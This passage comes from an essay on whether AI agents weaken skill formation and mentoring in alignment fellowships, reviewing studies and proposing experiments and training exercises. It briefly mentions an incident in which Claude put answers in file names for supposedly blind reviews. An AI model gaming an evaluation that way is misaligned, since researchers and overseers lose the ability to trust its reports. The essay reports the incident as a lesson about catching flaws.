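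In *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, a software developer objects that the comparison is unfair. The coding platform seems to have lacked code completion and other normal tools, so the group without AI had worse equipment and was under more stress. In their last pilot, Shen and Tamkin saw people without AI lose time on ordinary Python syntax, so they added syntax hints for the main study. Some of the gap may still come from typing code without any help rather than from the lack of AI in particular. But worse equipment should make a library harder to learn, and the group without AI learned more.

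### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people who had the assistant into six groups by how they used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Got code first, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
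| Asked only conceptual questions and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had the assistant debug or check code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. The twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. On these numbers, using the assistant to understand the library did not lower scores, and the lower average among AI users came entirely from those who handed over the coding or the debugging.

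The groups are too small to support much more than that. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points (4.15 / 0.738 is 5.6 points out of 27), so an average of two people is uncertain by about 15 points in either direction, and an average of four by about 10. The 86% could be luck, and the order within the top three rows or within the bottom three means little. The gap between the two halves is probably too large to be chance, even though the halves were split by score. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and someone curious about Trio would both ask more questions and remember more of the answers. Anthropic says the analysis doesn't show that the way people used AI caused the difference.

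According to the developer's review, the people in the bottom row spent the longest and scored the lowest. They also ran into errors, but the assistant fixed them. People seem to learn from errors when they work out the cause themselves, so a fellow who pastes the errors from each failed training run into an agent may learn little from them. Typing out the code doesn't seem to help, since people who retyped the assistant's code did no better on the quiz than people who pasted it.

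### What one session leaves open

The whole experiment took about an hour. The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so the results don't show whether the gap would last a week. Nobody took the quiz without doing the tasks first, so it isn't clear how much of the 50% came from what people already knew about similar libraries.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had coded for at least seven years and only four for three years or less. They were new to Trio but not to programming, so they represent graduates in their first job poorly and many fellows reasonably well.

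Participants used GPT-4o, a 2024 chat model that they had to keep prompting, whereas an agent needs only one instruction. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents, partly because writing a question makes a person think about the problem.

To test the third view, an experiment has to give both groups the same number of hours. Shen and Tamkin gave both groups the same tasks, but on this view a fellow with agents will do more tasks, and harder ones, in the same time. If agents let her run three small projects in the time that one used to take, she can learn half as much from each and still learn more overall, as long as the later projects teach her something new.

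### Agents, and time spent thinking alone

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half had an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Nobody told the students that they would later answer questions about their code.

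The agent users finished faster and more accurately, but they understood their code much less well (d > 0.80). The comprehension questions covered, for example, which functions the code contained and how the page would behave if a line changed. In a second task, everyone had 20 minutes to add features using only the limited chatbot. The agent users did slightly better because they started from better code, but they did worse after adjustment for the quality of that code.

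Students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time scored 78% on the questions, and students who let edits through automatically scored 62%. The groups had seven and six people, so these figures are only suggestive. Both groups scored below the chatbot group's average.

The agent also made it harder to tell from the games who needed help. Among chatbot users, students who had done better on a web-programming test beforehand built more accurate games. Among agent users, nearly everyone's game was accurate, and the earlier test predicted only how well they understood it. A mentor who sees a working result each week faces the same problem. *All Quiet on the AI Front* (2026), an essay on undergraduate mathematics research as seen from Duluth, similarly warns that AI can make it harder for mentors to notice when a student needs support or a project is too ambitious.

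In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) studied the thinking that AI replaces. Their 124 participants put six objects in order from five clues, first for about eight minutes without help, then for 20 minutes in which some could get help, and then again without it. Each press of a help button revealed the correct place of one object and deducted a fraction of a point. The researchers randomly assigned participants to help with a low penalty, help with a high penalty or no help.

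Everyone improved with practice. Between the first and last phases, people without help gained 1.95 correct placements a minute, people with expensive help 1.66, and people with cheap help 1.32. This order fits the idea that easy help slows learning, but the difference between the no-help and cheap-help groups is statistically significant only under a lenient test. Final accuracy was the same in all three groups, and the people with cheap help were slower.

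In Wu and colleagues' study, people who worked on a puzzle for longer before asking for help improved more, but the number of requests did not predict improvement. One more minute alone, out of 20 minutes, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy at the end and 2.5% faster answers. The researchers didn't assign people to think alone for longer, so keener players may have both waited longer and improved more. People who had used help also did worse afterwards than their assisted scores predicted, which is a reason for fellowships not to judge a fellow's progress only by what she produces with agents.

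Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, brings together other trials with opposite results. In one with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. In trials with 1,222 people in total, assistance lowered unaided performance by about 0.42. The gains were mainly among people who asked for explanations, and the losses were mainly among people who asked for solutions. Those people chose how to use the AI, as Shen and Tamkin's participants did.

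An earlier trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students provides stronger evidence on this point because it randomly assigned the kind of help. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower on a later exam than students who practised without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers showed no detectable loss. Trials of AI tutors in 2026 also gave opposite results depending on how teachers used the tutors.

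The wider literature is large but weak. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) cites a review of 58 studies of AI agents in programming education, about two-thirds of which reported over-reliance that led to superficial learning. Fan cites a separate review of 56 studies in which only 21% had enough participants to meet minimum standards.

### Practice over months and years

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a much longer period, using the records of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao inferred it from how people practiced. Someone who pastes in AI solutions should solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts overall, and make fewer quick retries after a failure.

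Yao then compared people who had competed in the international finals of two contests that ban AI and hold qualifying rounds with people who had not. Among the 5,283 non-finalists, those whose practice looked one standard deviation more AI-like gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, or 6% of the average gain. Among the 1,407 finalists, there was no clear link between AI-like practice and rating gains. In one of the contests, newer competitors whose practice had become more AI-like belonged to higher-scoring teams, though this result is borderline (p = 0.055).

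Yao suggests that some people use AI to practise more and others use it to avoid practising, and that the qualifying rounds mostly select the first group. But these are correlations, and the change in practice habits doesn't coincide with the release of any AI tool. The result for the finalists also depends partly on which of them stayed active on the site. Even if AI caused the 18-point drop, that was a small loss for an ordinary user over several years.

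An experiment that Yao summarises found a similar split among patent lawyers, who had AI for three months and then did a task without it. Only the senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had AI. The juniors showed no average gain, but their scores were more often either poor or good. If AI affects fellows in this way, a programme's average could stay the same while some fellows learned faster than before and others hardly learned at all. The mentor might not be able to tell which were which from the results their agents produced.

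Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. Most said they used AI mainly for work they could check and avoided it where they couldn't judge the answer. But one let AI write a business rule they hadn't mastered for a financial project. The client noticed an error, and the team had to reverse operations.

In 12 of the 13 interviews, people had stopped asking senior colleagues how to write something and instead asked about design or whether their solution fitted the company's rules. This supports the third view, since a mentor's hour is better spent on whether an experiment answers the question than on why the code crashed. But most said that they learned less deeply. One intern said he could probably send a rocket to NASA with AI, but not without it.

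Employers now want people who can judge code, but juniors used to acquire that judgement by writing it. Bastos and Ribeiro call this a "formative paradox". Their evidence comes from self-reports, which aren't always reliable. Nearly all the participants thought that AI makes people dependent, but nearly all denied that they had become dependent themselves.

Fan argues that AI companies' usage records can't show how much novices learn when AI does part of the work, because they contain what a person asked for and received, but not what the person could do alone afterwards. The 400,000 Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed have this limit, since nobody tested whether the novices in those sessions later improved. Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to tests they take without AI.

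### Noticing a wrong result

Except for those on lawyers' drafting and school exams, these studies measured whether people understood code, solved puzzles or did well in programming contests. Alignment researchers need some of these skills, but they also need to notice when a result is wrong and choose experiments worth running.

Understanding code helps catch only some wrong results. A fellow who reads a scoring program carefully may see that it counts refusals as honest answers. The conclusion can also be wrong when the code is correct, for instance if a model answers trivia questions honestly and the write-up concludes that it will be honest when it works as an agent. At MATS, beyarkay found faults in Claude's datasets by reading the replies. A quiz on the code that produced those datasets would not have tested the ability to find those faults.

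Many researchers believe that hands-on skill and research taste grow together. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on handing research over to agents, traces taste, and the instinct that a result is "too clean to be real", to tedious hands-on work, such as a PhD student spending weeks reimplementing a baseline. Most senior researchers learned that way, but that doesn't show whether another way would have worked.

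The closest evidence comes from medicine. A study that Yao cites found that after doctors began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies, their detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational and covered doctors who already had the skill, not newcomers who never acquire it.

To measure whether people notice errors in *EduPanel* (2026), a system in which AI models rate teaching videos, researchers planted errors among the ratings and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Even when they disagreed with a rating, they often left their own unchanged. Noticing a problem and acting on it may therefore need separate tests.

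### An experiment on fellows

A fellowship could run a test of this kind on its own fellows. In the first weeks, every fellow would spend the same number of hours, perhaps 60, on small pieces of research such as reproducing a paper, running an evaluation suite and training a probe. The organisers would randomly assign half of them to work by hand, with web search but no AI. The other half would direct agents and complete as many pieces as they could. Equal hours would test the third view fairly, because the fellows with agents could use the time they saved to see more results. Afterwards all fellows would use agents freely on their own projects.

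Each mentor should have fellows in both halves, so that a good mentor helps both equally. The organisers would also need to record what the first half did, because in Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, 35% and about 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

To test whether fellows notice wrong results, the organisers could give each fellow 20 short write-ups of alignment experiments, with code, data and plots. Ten would contain a planted flaw, such as a probe that had learned sentence length or a file name that gave away the answer to a "blind" reviewer. The fellow would say which results she trusted and what was wrong with the others. Her score would be the share of flaws she caught minus the share of sound results she rejected. Someone who rejected everything would score zero. The *EduPanel* experts would score 34 points (44 − 10).

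*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a kind of question that would suit this test. The theory is that people learn to judge evidence mainly by checking it themselves, so an assistant that is always right may teach them less than one they know makes mistakes. There are no data for this yet, only simulations. Trattner distinguishes between questions that a person can answer by copying the AI's verdict and questions that require the person to check the evidence. In an alignment example of the second kind, a write-up might claim that a training method stops a model lying when it works as an agent, but give evidence only from chat conversations. The reader would be asked which change to the experiment would alter what they should conclude: twice as many conversations, a new random seed, or a test on agent tasks. An AI's verdict that the evidence is insufficient wouldn't tell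 the reader which one to choose.

Fellows should take half the test without AI, to show what they have learned, and half with an agent that sometimes reports that a flawed result is fine, which is closer to the job they will do. They should take versions of the test before the programme, at the end, and again six months later, because a gap that disappears within six months matters little to the field.

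Research taste is harder to score. Organisers could show fellows pairs of proposals for experiments that a lab had run but not published, then ask them to predict the results and say which experiment was more worth running. The organisers could check the predictions against the results, but they would have to compare the choices with those of senior researchers who had seen neither the results nor any fellow's answers. If the senior researchers agreed with each other on only 60% of pairs, the test could hardly distinguish a fellow with good taste from one without it.

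Before using either test, the organisers should give it to some mentors and some applicants. If mentors don't clearly do better, the test doesn't measure what experience teaches.

The experiment would need more people than one might expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, each half needs about

16 / d²

people. A gap as large as Shen and Tamkin's would take about 30 in each half. A gap of 0.5, which would still matter, would take 64, or 128 fellows in all. MATS has trained roughly a hundred people a year on average since late 2021, so it would probably need more than one cohort or the help of other fellowships. If scores before the programme predicted later ones well (a correlation of 0.6), the organisers could allow for them and would need about 82 fellows.

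If the fellows who worked by hand caught more flaws six months later, this would support the view that the field is losing its training ground. If both groups improved equally, or the fellows with agents did better, newcomers could safely skip much of the routine work. The fellows who worked by hand might also become better at catching flaws, while those with agents, having seen more results, became better at choosing experiments. The field would then have to decide which skill is scarcer. If neither group improved, 60 hours might be too few, or people may acquire judgement in other ways, such as weekly arguments with a mentor about what a result means.

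## Whether today's mentees will become mentors

A fellow who can spot a wrong result is ready to do her own research. Training someone else is harder, because she has to work out what that person has misunderstood, and she has little time to do it. MATS tells its fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor.

### What a mentor has to be able to do

In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, Nanda separates the daily work of coding and running experiments from research taste. Taste takes a long time to learn, because feedback on it is poor, but little time to use. So in 90 minutes a week, he can use his own taste to help each pair of fellows choose a problem, notice a dead end, or design an experiment that rules out other explanations.

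A mentor first has to find a project that a beginner can finish in twelve weeks and that will teach her something even if the idea fails. That requires a sense of how long each step takes and where it usually goes wrong. Most mentors got that sense by running experiments themselves, but agents have changed both the timing and the common failures. A mentor who last trained a probe by hand in 2023 may set a project that now takes two days, while a recent fellow who has directed agents for a year may judge a project's size better.

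Hands-on experience probably matters most for reading a beginner's results. Suppose a fellow brings a plot in which a probe separates true statements from false ones 99% of the time, and concludes that the model represents truth. A good mentor asks whether the true and false statements differed in length. If she hasn't checked, the mentor has learned that she treats a high score as proof of what the model represents, and that her next experiments should be about controls. Mentors most easily recognise mistakes they have made or watched others make, and people who learned with agents will know some newer ones. After finding that Claude had put the answer in the file names for its "blind" reviews, beyarkay would probably look for the same fault in a mentee's project, while a more senior researcher might not.

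The mentor also has to know when to step in. If he explains a bug at once, the fellow learns little from it, but if he waits a week too long, she loses a twelfth of her programme. People seem to learn this more from mentoring than from doing research. In MATS's 2024 survey of 72 alumni, the mentors who provided less value generally had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience.

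Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's who now mentors his own stream of fellows, writes on MATS's site that he finds steering projects somewhat easier than teaching someone to execute fast from scratch. If agents do the executing, he can spend more of the hour steering, as the third view predicts. But Conmy learned to steer when fellows did much more of the execution by hand.

### How many fellows go on to mentor

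No one seems to have published the share of MATS alumni who now mentor. The 2024 survey covered jobs, publications and collaborators, and another MATS survey in 2025 asked 123 respondents about employers, papers and funding. According to MATS's website, 75% of alumni from before 2026 now work in alignment, transparency or security, but people can work in the field for years without supervising anyone.

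A mentee can become a mentor quickly. Turner and Cloud write that Alex Cloud was Alex Turner's mentee in summer 2024 and became his co-mentor in the next cohort, about half a year later. Lisa Thiergart, another of Turner's mentees, became a research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Marius Hobbhahn was one of the advisers who helped MATS choose its mentors for two cohorts.

Nanda's record gives a rough estimate of how often mentees go on to lead others. By August 2025 he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years. Conmy was leading a team under him at Google DeepMind, and two others were leading research teams at UK AISI. That is three of the 50, or 6%. The true share who supervise someone is probably higher, because Nanda was listing highlights and his latest fellows had not had time to lead anything. But he is an unusually experienced mentor, so the share may be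 lower among other mentors' fellows. Most of Nanda's mentees also trained before agents could do much of the execution, so the figure is a baseline for the old way of learning.

Newcomers to mentoring can start at SPAR, a part-time remote programme that typically looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late PhD student or a MATS fellow. It offered more than 130 projects in its spring 2026 round. Mentors give 2 to 10 hours a week, and in return they get help with their research and practice in managing it. Agents make the help less valuable, but mentors can't get the management practice from agents.

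For now, plenty of people want to mentor. In MATS's summer 2023 programme, only about two willing mentors missed out. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor and asked for 223 fellows in total, while MATS expected to have 80 places.

| MATS cohort | Applied to mentor | Mentors | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter 2024–25 | 87 | 38 | 77 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 115 | 57 | 98 | 1.7 |
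| Summer 2026 | not published | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |

The last column is approximate, because many projects have several mentors and MATS may not have counted them consistently. The number of mentor applications also seems to conflict with the shortage of supervisors that MATS's interviewees reported. One explanation is that offering a fellow an hour or two a week for a summer is much easier than taking responsibility for a junior employee. Another is that some applicants may not have been good enough to mentor. Advisers rated each applicant out of ten, and MATS generally took those who scored seven or more, plus some who scored between five and seven in neglected research areas. MATS also had limited places, so the number it turned away doesn't show how many were unfit.

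### Mentors in Google Summer of Code

The closest evidence on how AI affects whether mentees become mentors comes from open-source software. Since 2005, Google Summer of Code has paid newcomers a stipend to work on open-source projects under experienced contributors. More than 1,000 organisations have taken part, and some newcomers return as mentors.

In *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied how AI is affecting this cycle. Three of the six researchers work at Google, which runs the programme. The team read every thread on the mentors' private mailing list from November 2022 to March 2026 and kept the 15 about AI and mentoring. These threads had 194 replies and involved mentors from 25 organisations, and all dated from March 2025 or later. In June and July 2026 the team interviewed 15 mentors and administrators, chosen from 132 volunteers to cover a range of experience,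 organisation size and opinion. Five felt positive about AI tools in open-source development, four felt negative and six were neutral.

The mentors' main complaint was that submitted work no longer showed what its author understood. Organisations used to judge applicants by their proposals and by small first contributions, which are the open-source version of starter tasks. Some proposals still contained the chatbot's covering line. One mentor accepted an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then found that they couldn't use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another organisation used to tell applicants apart with tasks of graded difficulty, but AI can now do those tasks, so it has to meet applicants more often.

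The problem continued after mentees were selected. Some went quiet, so their mentors no longer heard how they were thinking. When one mentor asked contributors why they had made a change, the contributors replied with an AI-generated answer. One mentee told the same mentor that new work would have to wait until the mentee's AI usage limit renewed.

So mentors spent more time checking and less time teaching. One received 5,000-line submissions that contributors expected back within two days. Others reminded people of the rules, looked for signs of rule-breaking, and asked each other whether to fail a contributor who had ignored a ban. With less teaching, mentors also lose a chance to improve. One remembered debugging alongside a contributor as hard mental work that had helped them both grow.

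Mentors also reported gains. AI reviewers gave contributors immediate feedback, though one mentor found they caught syntax errors but missed errors in project-specific logic. Another mentor used AI summaries of meetings and code to keep up, and said managing the time would have been a struggle three or four years earlier. A third thought AI helped mentees ask more nuanced questions.

One organisation, with fewer than ten regular contributors, withdrew from the programme because AI-related work exceeded its capacity. Many alignment groups are about that size. Others spoke of fatigue, but Xing and colleagues did not count how many mentors had left or whether fewer contributors were returning to mentor. The claim that AI is weakening renewal therefore rests on mentors' worries and one departure. The researchers also interviewed no mentees. A contributor who stops asking questions because an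 AI answers them in ten seconds may still be learning well, and her mentor would have no way to tell.

### Rules about authorship and rules about understanding

Each organisation in Summer of Code set its own rules on AI, and Xing and colleagues found two broad kinds. One kind concerned who wrote the code, and either banned AI for certain work or required contributors to disclose it. Mentors could hardly enforce these rules. They looked for emoji, outdated dependencies and oversized submissions, but such clues can't prove who wrote the code. Honest disclosure could also add to mentors' work. One mentor who learned that a contributor had used AI ran extra tests and estimated that the review took 20 to 30% longer.

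The other rules required contributors to be able to explain what they submitted, whether or not they had written it themselves. Mentors could enforce these rules by asking questions. When code looked AI-generated, one mentor asked the contributor, without accusing them, to justify the approach and describe how they had tested it. A contributor who couldn't answer had not met the requirement, and the mentor could tell from a partial answer what to teach next.

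The organisation that withdrew had a strict ban on AI. Another small organisation, which also banned AI completely, sat out one cycle because it had too few mentors. Both cases fit the argument that bans exhaust mentors, but small organisations have little spare capacity whatever their rules, and the second organisation did not blame AI. Xing and colleagues have turned their findings into a framework for choosing rules, and they say it will take several cycles to see whether the framework helps mentors return.

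Alignment fellowships have both strict and relaxed rules on applicants' use of language models. MATS forbids applicants to write any part of their application with a language model unless a particular test allows it, monitors for such use, and may disqualify those it catches. In 2025, Nanda told applicants to use language models freely in a 12-hour research task, because he wanted to see how well they would work with the tools they would have on the job. He held them responsible for the quality and rejected write-ups that read like "LLM slop". Judging the work this way avoids the question of who wrote it, but it can't show what applicants would understand without the tools. Many mentors also interview applicants before making offers, and those interviews can test this understanding.

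During a fellowship, mentors can already use the weekly meeting to check that fellows understand their work. This works better face to face, since a mentee can paste a written question into a chatbot. Mentors also have to ask about the conclusions, not only the code. A mentor could ask a fellow what her plot would look like if the model had refused half the prompts, or which result would have changed her mind. If an agent coached her on the answers the night before and she can apply them to a new plot, she has learned what the mentor wanted her to learn.

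Fellowship mentors probably have less to check than open-source mentors. MATS made about 120 offers from roughly 2,200 applications for summer 2026, and nobody has to maintain most research code for years. But hiring managers for alignment organisations rely on the same kinds of evidence that failed in Summer of Code, such as finished papers and code. They may come to rely more on references, which a mentor can honestly give only if they know what the fellow understands.

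### Questions that juniors stop asking

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Employees had begun taking questions to Claude first that they once took to colleagues, and one employee sent it 80 to 90% of those questions. A senior engineer was sad that junior people came with questions less often, but added that "they definitely get their questions answered more effectively and learn faster".

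If that engineer is right, juniors benefit, but seniors hear only the last fifth of their questions. Seniors then get less practice at mentoring and fewer chances to spot misunderstandings, which often show in how a junior words a question. The questions they still hear may be the most useful ones, though. Employees said that Claude handled routine questions and left colleagues the more complex ones, much as Bastos and Ribeiro's interns in Brazil had moved on to asking about design.

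About half of the interviewees saw no change in how their teams worked together, and many reported gains. On average, staff thought Claude made them 50% more productive and that 27% of the work they did with it would not have happened otherwise. One senior engineer said the tools were making juniors more productive and bolder in choosing projects. Another employee said testing ideas faster had sped up their learning in some areas. Others missed what they used to learn by accident while debugging, from reading documentation unrelated to the bug.

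Anthropic's staff were judging their own employer's product, and their answers were not anonymous. The interviewers took the first 53 people to respond, who may have had stronger opinions than the rest. The best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which needed much more supervision than current agents, so juniors may ask their seniors even less now. The claim that juniors learn faster is a senior's impression, which Anthropic didn't test.

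### A count of mentors

A small calculation shows how slowly a failure to produce mentors would become visible. Suppose a programme has 100 mentors, 10% of them leave each year, and it trains 120 fellows a year. A share f of those fellows become mentors three years later. Each year the number of mentors changes like this:

mentors next year = 0.9 × mentors this year + 120 × f

The number of mentors settles when as many join as leave each year, or when 0.1 × mentors = 120 × f, where f is the share of fellows who become mentors. If one fellow in ten becomes a mentor, 12 join each year and the number settles at 120. If one in twenty does, six join and it settles at 60. To hold the number at 100, one fellow in twelve must become a mentor.

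In the table, one in ten fellows from past cohorts becomes a mentor. In the last column, the share drops to one in twenty for everyone who trains from now on.

| Years from now | Mentors if one in ten continues | Mentors if it drops to one in twenty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 105 | 105 |
| 5 | 108 | 97 |
| 10 | 113 | 82 |
| 20 | 118 | 68 |
| Long run | 120 | 60 |

The number of mentors doesn't fall in the first three years, because the people who become mentors in that time have already trained, and it even grows. The first smaller group of new mentors arrives in the fourth year. By then the programme has trained three cohorts under the same conditions, so a change to the training would take another three years to have any effect. Anyone who expects people to hand alignment research over to AI before 2030 has no reason to worry about a fall that starts in the fourth year.

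The 100 mentors and 120 fellows are MATS's figures for summer 2026. Using 120 as a yearly total is a simplification, because MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. All the other inputs are guesses: the 10% who leave, the three-year delay, and the shares of one in ten and one in twenty. Nanda's three in 50 lies between the two shares. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* provides a weaker comparison. It estimated that 5 to 10% of participants in that programme, which lasts only a few weeks, plausibly become AI safety researchers at all. Cloud took half a year to become a co-mentor, so the delay may be much shorter than three years, in which case the fall would show sooner.

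The departure rate matters as much as the share of fellows who become mentors. If fatigue raised it from 10% to 20% a year, the long-run numbers of mentors would halve, to 60 and 30. Only 92 mentors would remain after the first year, so the loss would show immediately. A programme that tracks only its number of mentors would therefore notice the fatigue described in Summer of Code long before it noticed that its fellows were not learning to teach.

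Training more fellows doesn't improve the ratio of fellows to mentors. If 360 fellows train each year and one in twenty becomes a mentor, the number of mentors settles at 180, which is still two fellows a year for each mentor. MATS ran its winter 2024–25 cohort with about two fellows per mentor, so this would be a return to an earlier level rather than a collapse. It would be harder to manage if each fellow's work also took a quarter longer to check, because two fellows would then need as much reviewing time as two and a half do now.

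The calculation leaves out mentors who trained elsewhere. If five a year came from universities or other fields, the long-run numbers would rise to 170 and 110, both above today's 100. The number of current MATS mentors who are former fellows is not public, so the number who come from outside is also a guess.

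## Tasks set for learning rather than output

A fellowship director has to decide which work her next cohort should still do by hand, and she can't wait ten years to see whether this year's fellows become good mentors. A training task is one that a mentor sets because doing it teaches something, even though an AI could do it faster. Senior researchers needed the results of starter tasks, but nobody needs the result of a training task, so it is worth doing only if the fellow can do more afterwards. People have proposed several such tasks, but almost nobody has measured whether they work.

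### Reproducing a result by hand

Neel Nanda suggests that beginners reproduce a key result from a published paper and then extend it. One of his examples is Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth*, which showed that true and false statements separate cleanly in a model's activations. A beginner could rebuild the paper's probes on a newer model and look for cases where they fail, learning to turn a written method into a working experiment. Nanda wants people to use AI extensively on such projects, but to redo key experiments by hand before writing them up if AI wrote most of the code. He is stricter about tutorials, where he wants people to use AI only as a tutor in a chat window and never paste in its code.

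ARENA, a course in London for people moving into AI safety, consists largely of such tutorials. In the interpretability week, participants reproduce results from well-known papers, and ARENA has exercises on the truth probes. ARENA (2026) surveyed the 26 people who finished its eighth course, which ran for five weeks in May and June. Their average rating of their own skill rose from 3.0 to 6.0 out of 10 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluating language models. They guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks.

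These are self-assessments. The course had no comparison group, and nobody tested the participants months later. One participant thought ARENA hadn't taught the material much faster than private study would have, but valued the structure and motivation that got them to study at all. If that is common, setting the hours aside may matter more than the choice of exercise. The best evidence that doing the work by hand teaches something is still Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which people who had fixed more of their own errors scored higher on the quiz.

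*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* would replace much of the teaching with short research sprints. It also suggests a week of contributing to open-source packages alongside their maintainers, partly to develop taste in software now that language models write so much of it. Reproducing papers mostly doesn't train that skill, because research code rarely has to last. But the week would take up maintainers' time, and Google Summer of Code mentors were already struggling with newcomers' AI-written submissions.

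### Writing down predictions

Nanda also advises researchers to predict what will happen before they try something, and to work out afterwards what they missed. It can take months to learn whether a research idea was good, so he wants people to learn as much as possible from each attempt. Predicting and reviewing a single experiment takes a few minutes. An agent can't do it for a fellow, because the exercise is meant to test her own expectations.

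Forecasters usually score predictions with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability someone gave to an outcome, and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a fellow gives an 80% chance to the result she expects in each of ten experiments, and she is right six times. She scores 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64, or 0.28. Her overconfidence gave her a worse score than the 0.25 she would have got by saying 50% every time.

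Ten predictions are too few to judge a fellow by. Someone whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time will still get six or fewer out of ten right about 12% of the time. With forty predictions, the chance of getting 60% or fewer right is below 1%. A fellow can also earn a good score by running only experiments with obvious results, so her mentor has to look at what she chose to test as well as how well she predicted the results.

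The essayist Gwern Branwen recommends calibration training, in which people answer a few hundred trivia questions, give a probability for each answer, and see how often they were right. In *Fake Journal Club* he says that about an hour of this teaches people what 50% certainty feels like. The training would be a quick way to start, but he gives no evidence that it leads researchers to choose better experiments.

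*Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and Cope* describes an exercise in planning. People play a puzzle game that they would normally learn by moving around, but they have to write out a complete solution first and try to get it right the first time. The designer had run only trial versions of the workshop. The exercise may suit alignment research better now than it did before agents. When a training run took a week of a junior's effort, she had a reason to plan it carefully. Now that an agent can start ten runs in an afternoon, she needs another reason to plan.

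### Finding planted errors

Most researchers learn to question papers by watching a mentor or a journal club do it, which Gwern considers slow and haphazard. He proposes training people on papers that contain deliberate errors. He would change a few key numbers, by a factor of up to ten for beginners and by no more than 10% for experts. He thinks this is better than faking a whole paper, because the reader of a fake makes only one guess after perhaps an hour of work and may spot it from its style. A language model could also write three false versions of the next paragraph and ask the reader to pick the real one, which would give readers an answer every few minutes. Gwern built his proposal around GPT-3, a 2020 model, and reports no trial of the method.

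In alignment, the test of whether fellows notice flaws planted in finished analyses could also serve as an exercise. An agent could easily produce dozens of these analyses, but the flaws it plants on request may differ from the ones agents introduce by accident. A fellowship could instead save the real mistakes its fellows find, such as the file names that gave away the answer to beyarkay's "blind" reviewer, and use them as exercises for the next cohort.

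Nanda suggests a version without planted errors, in which people look for flaws in real papers and, where possible, run experiments to check them. This is more realistic, but it has no answer key, so a mentor has to judge whether an objection is any good.

### Explaining work to a mentor, and watching the mentor decide

To protect their projects, some organisations in Summer of Code required contributors to explain code that AI had written for them. A mentor can set the same requirement for a fellow's benefit. The fellow has an agent build something, takes it apart, and then answers questions about it without using AI. She finds out what she doesn't understand before it affects her conclusions. The main drawback is the time it takes the mentor.

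*Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) mentions software with similar checks, which holds back AI-written code until the learner has engaged with the problem, for instance by explaining it. Learners may welcome this. Brown University (2026) is studying a course in which students built programs with Claude, and so far most were concerned that they didn't understand their own code. Neither group has tested whether explaining the work makes a researcher better at judging the next piece.

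Tasks that teach research taste are harder to set. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped create the study of models' inner workings, published five suggestions in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021). The first is to write a list of research ideas, have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss any disagreements. A researcher gets only a few real results a year to train her judgement on. A mentor's ratings are less reliable, but the researcher can get far more of them, because rating twenty ideas and discussing the disagreements might take an hour.

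Olah also recommends interviewing researchers about how they choose problems, and watching what happens when other people try one's own ideas. In Nanda's version, which fits into the weekly meeting, the fellow writes down her questions and the answers she expects from her mentor, then asks him and looks into any difference. When he makes a suggestion she didn't expect, she asks where it came from and repeats his reasoning in her own words until he agrees that she has understood it.

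Juniors used to pick this up in meetings without anyone planning it. These exercises teach it on purpose, and they work even if an agent ran the experiment. But they train juniors to agree with their mentor, who may be wrong. Olah included replies from researchers who raised this objection. Christian Szegedy, a machine-learning researcher, wrote that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected. Olah saw a lot of truth in that but warned of survivorship bias, since people whose bad ideas failed after they ignored good advice are less likely to tell the story. He called himself hardly an expert, and the only evidence he offered was his impression that exercises like these had helped him and an occasional person he mentored.

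### AI tools that teach as they work

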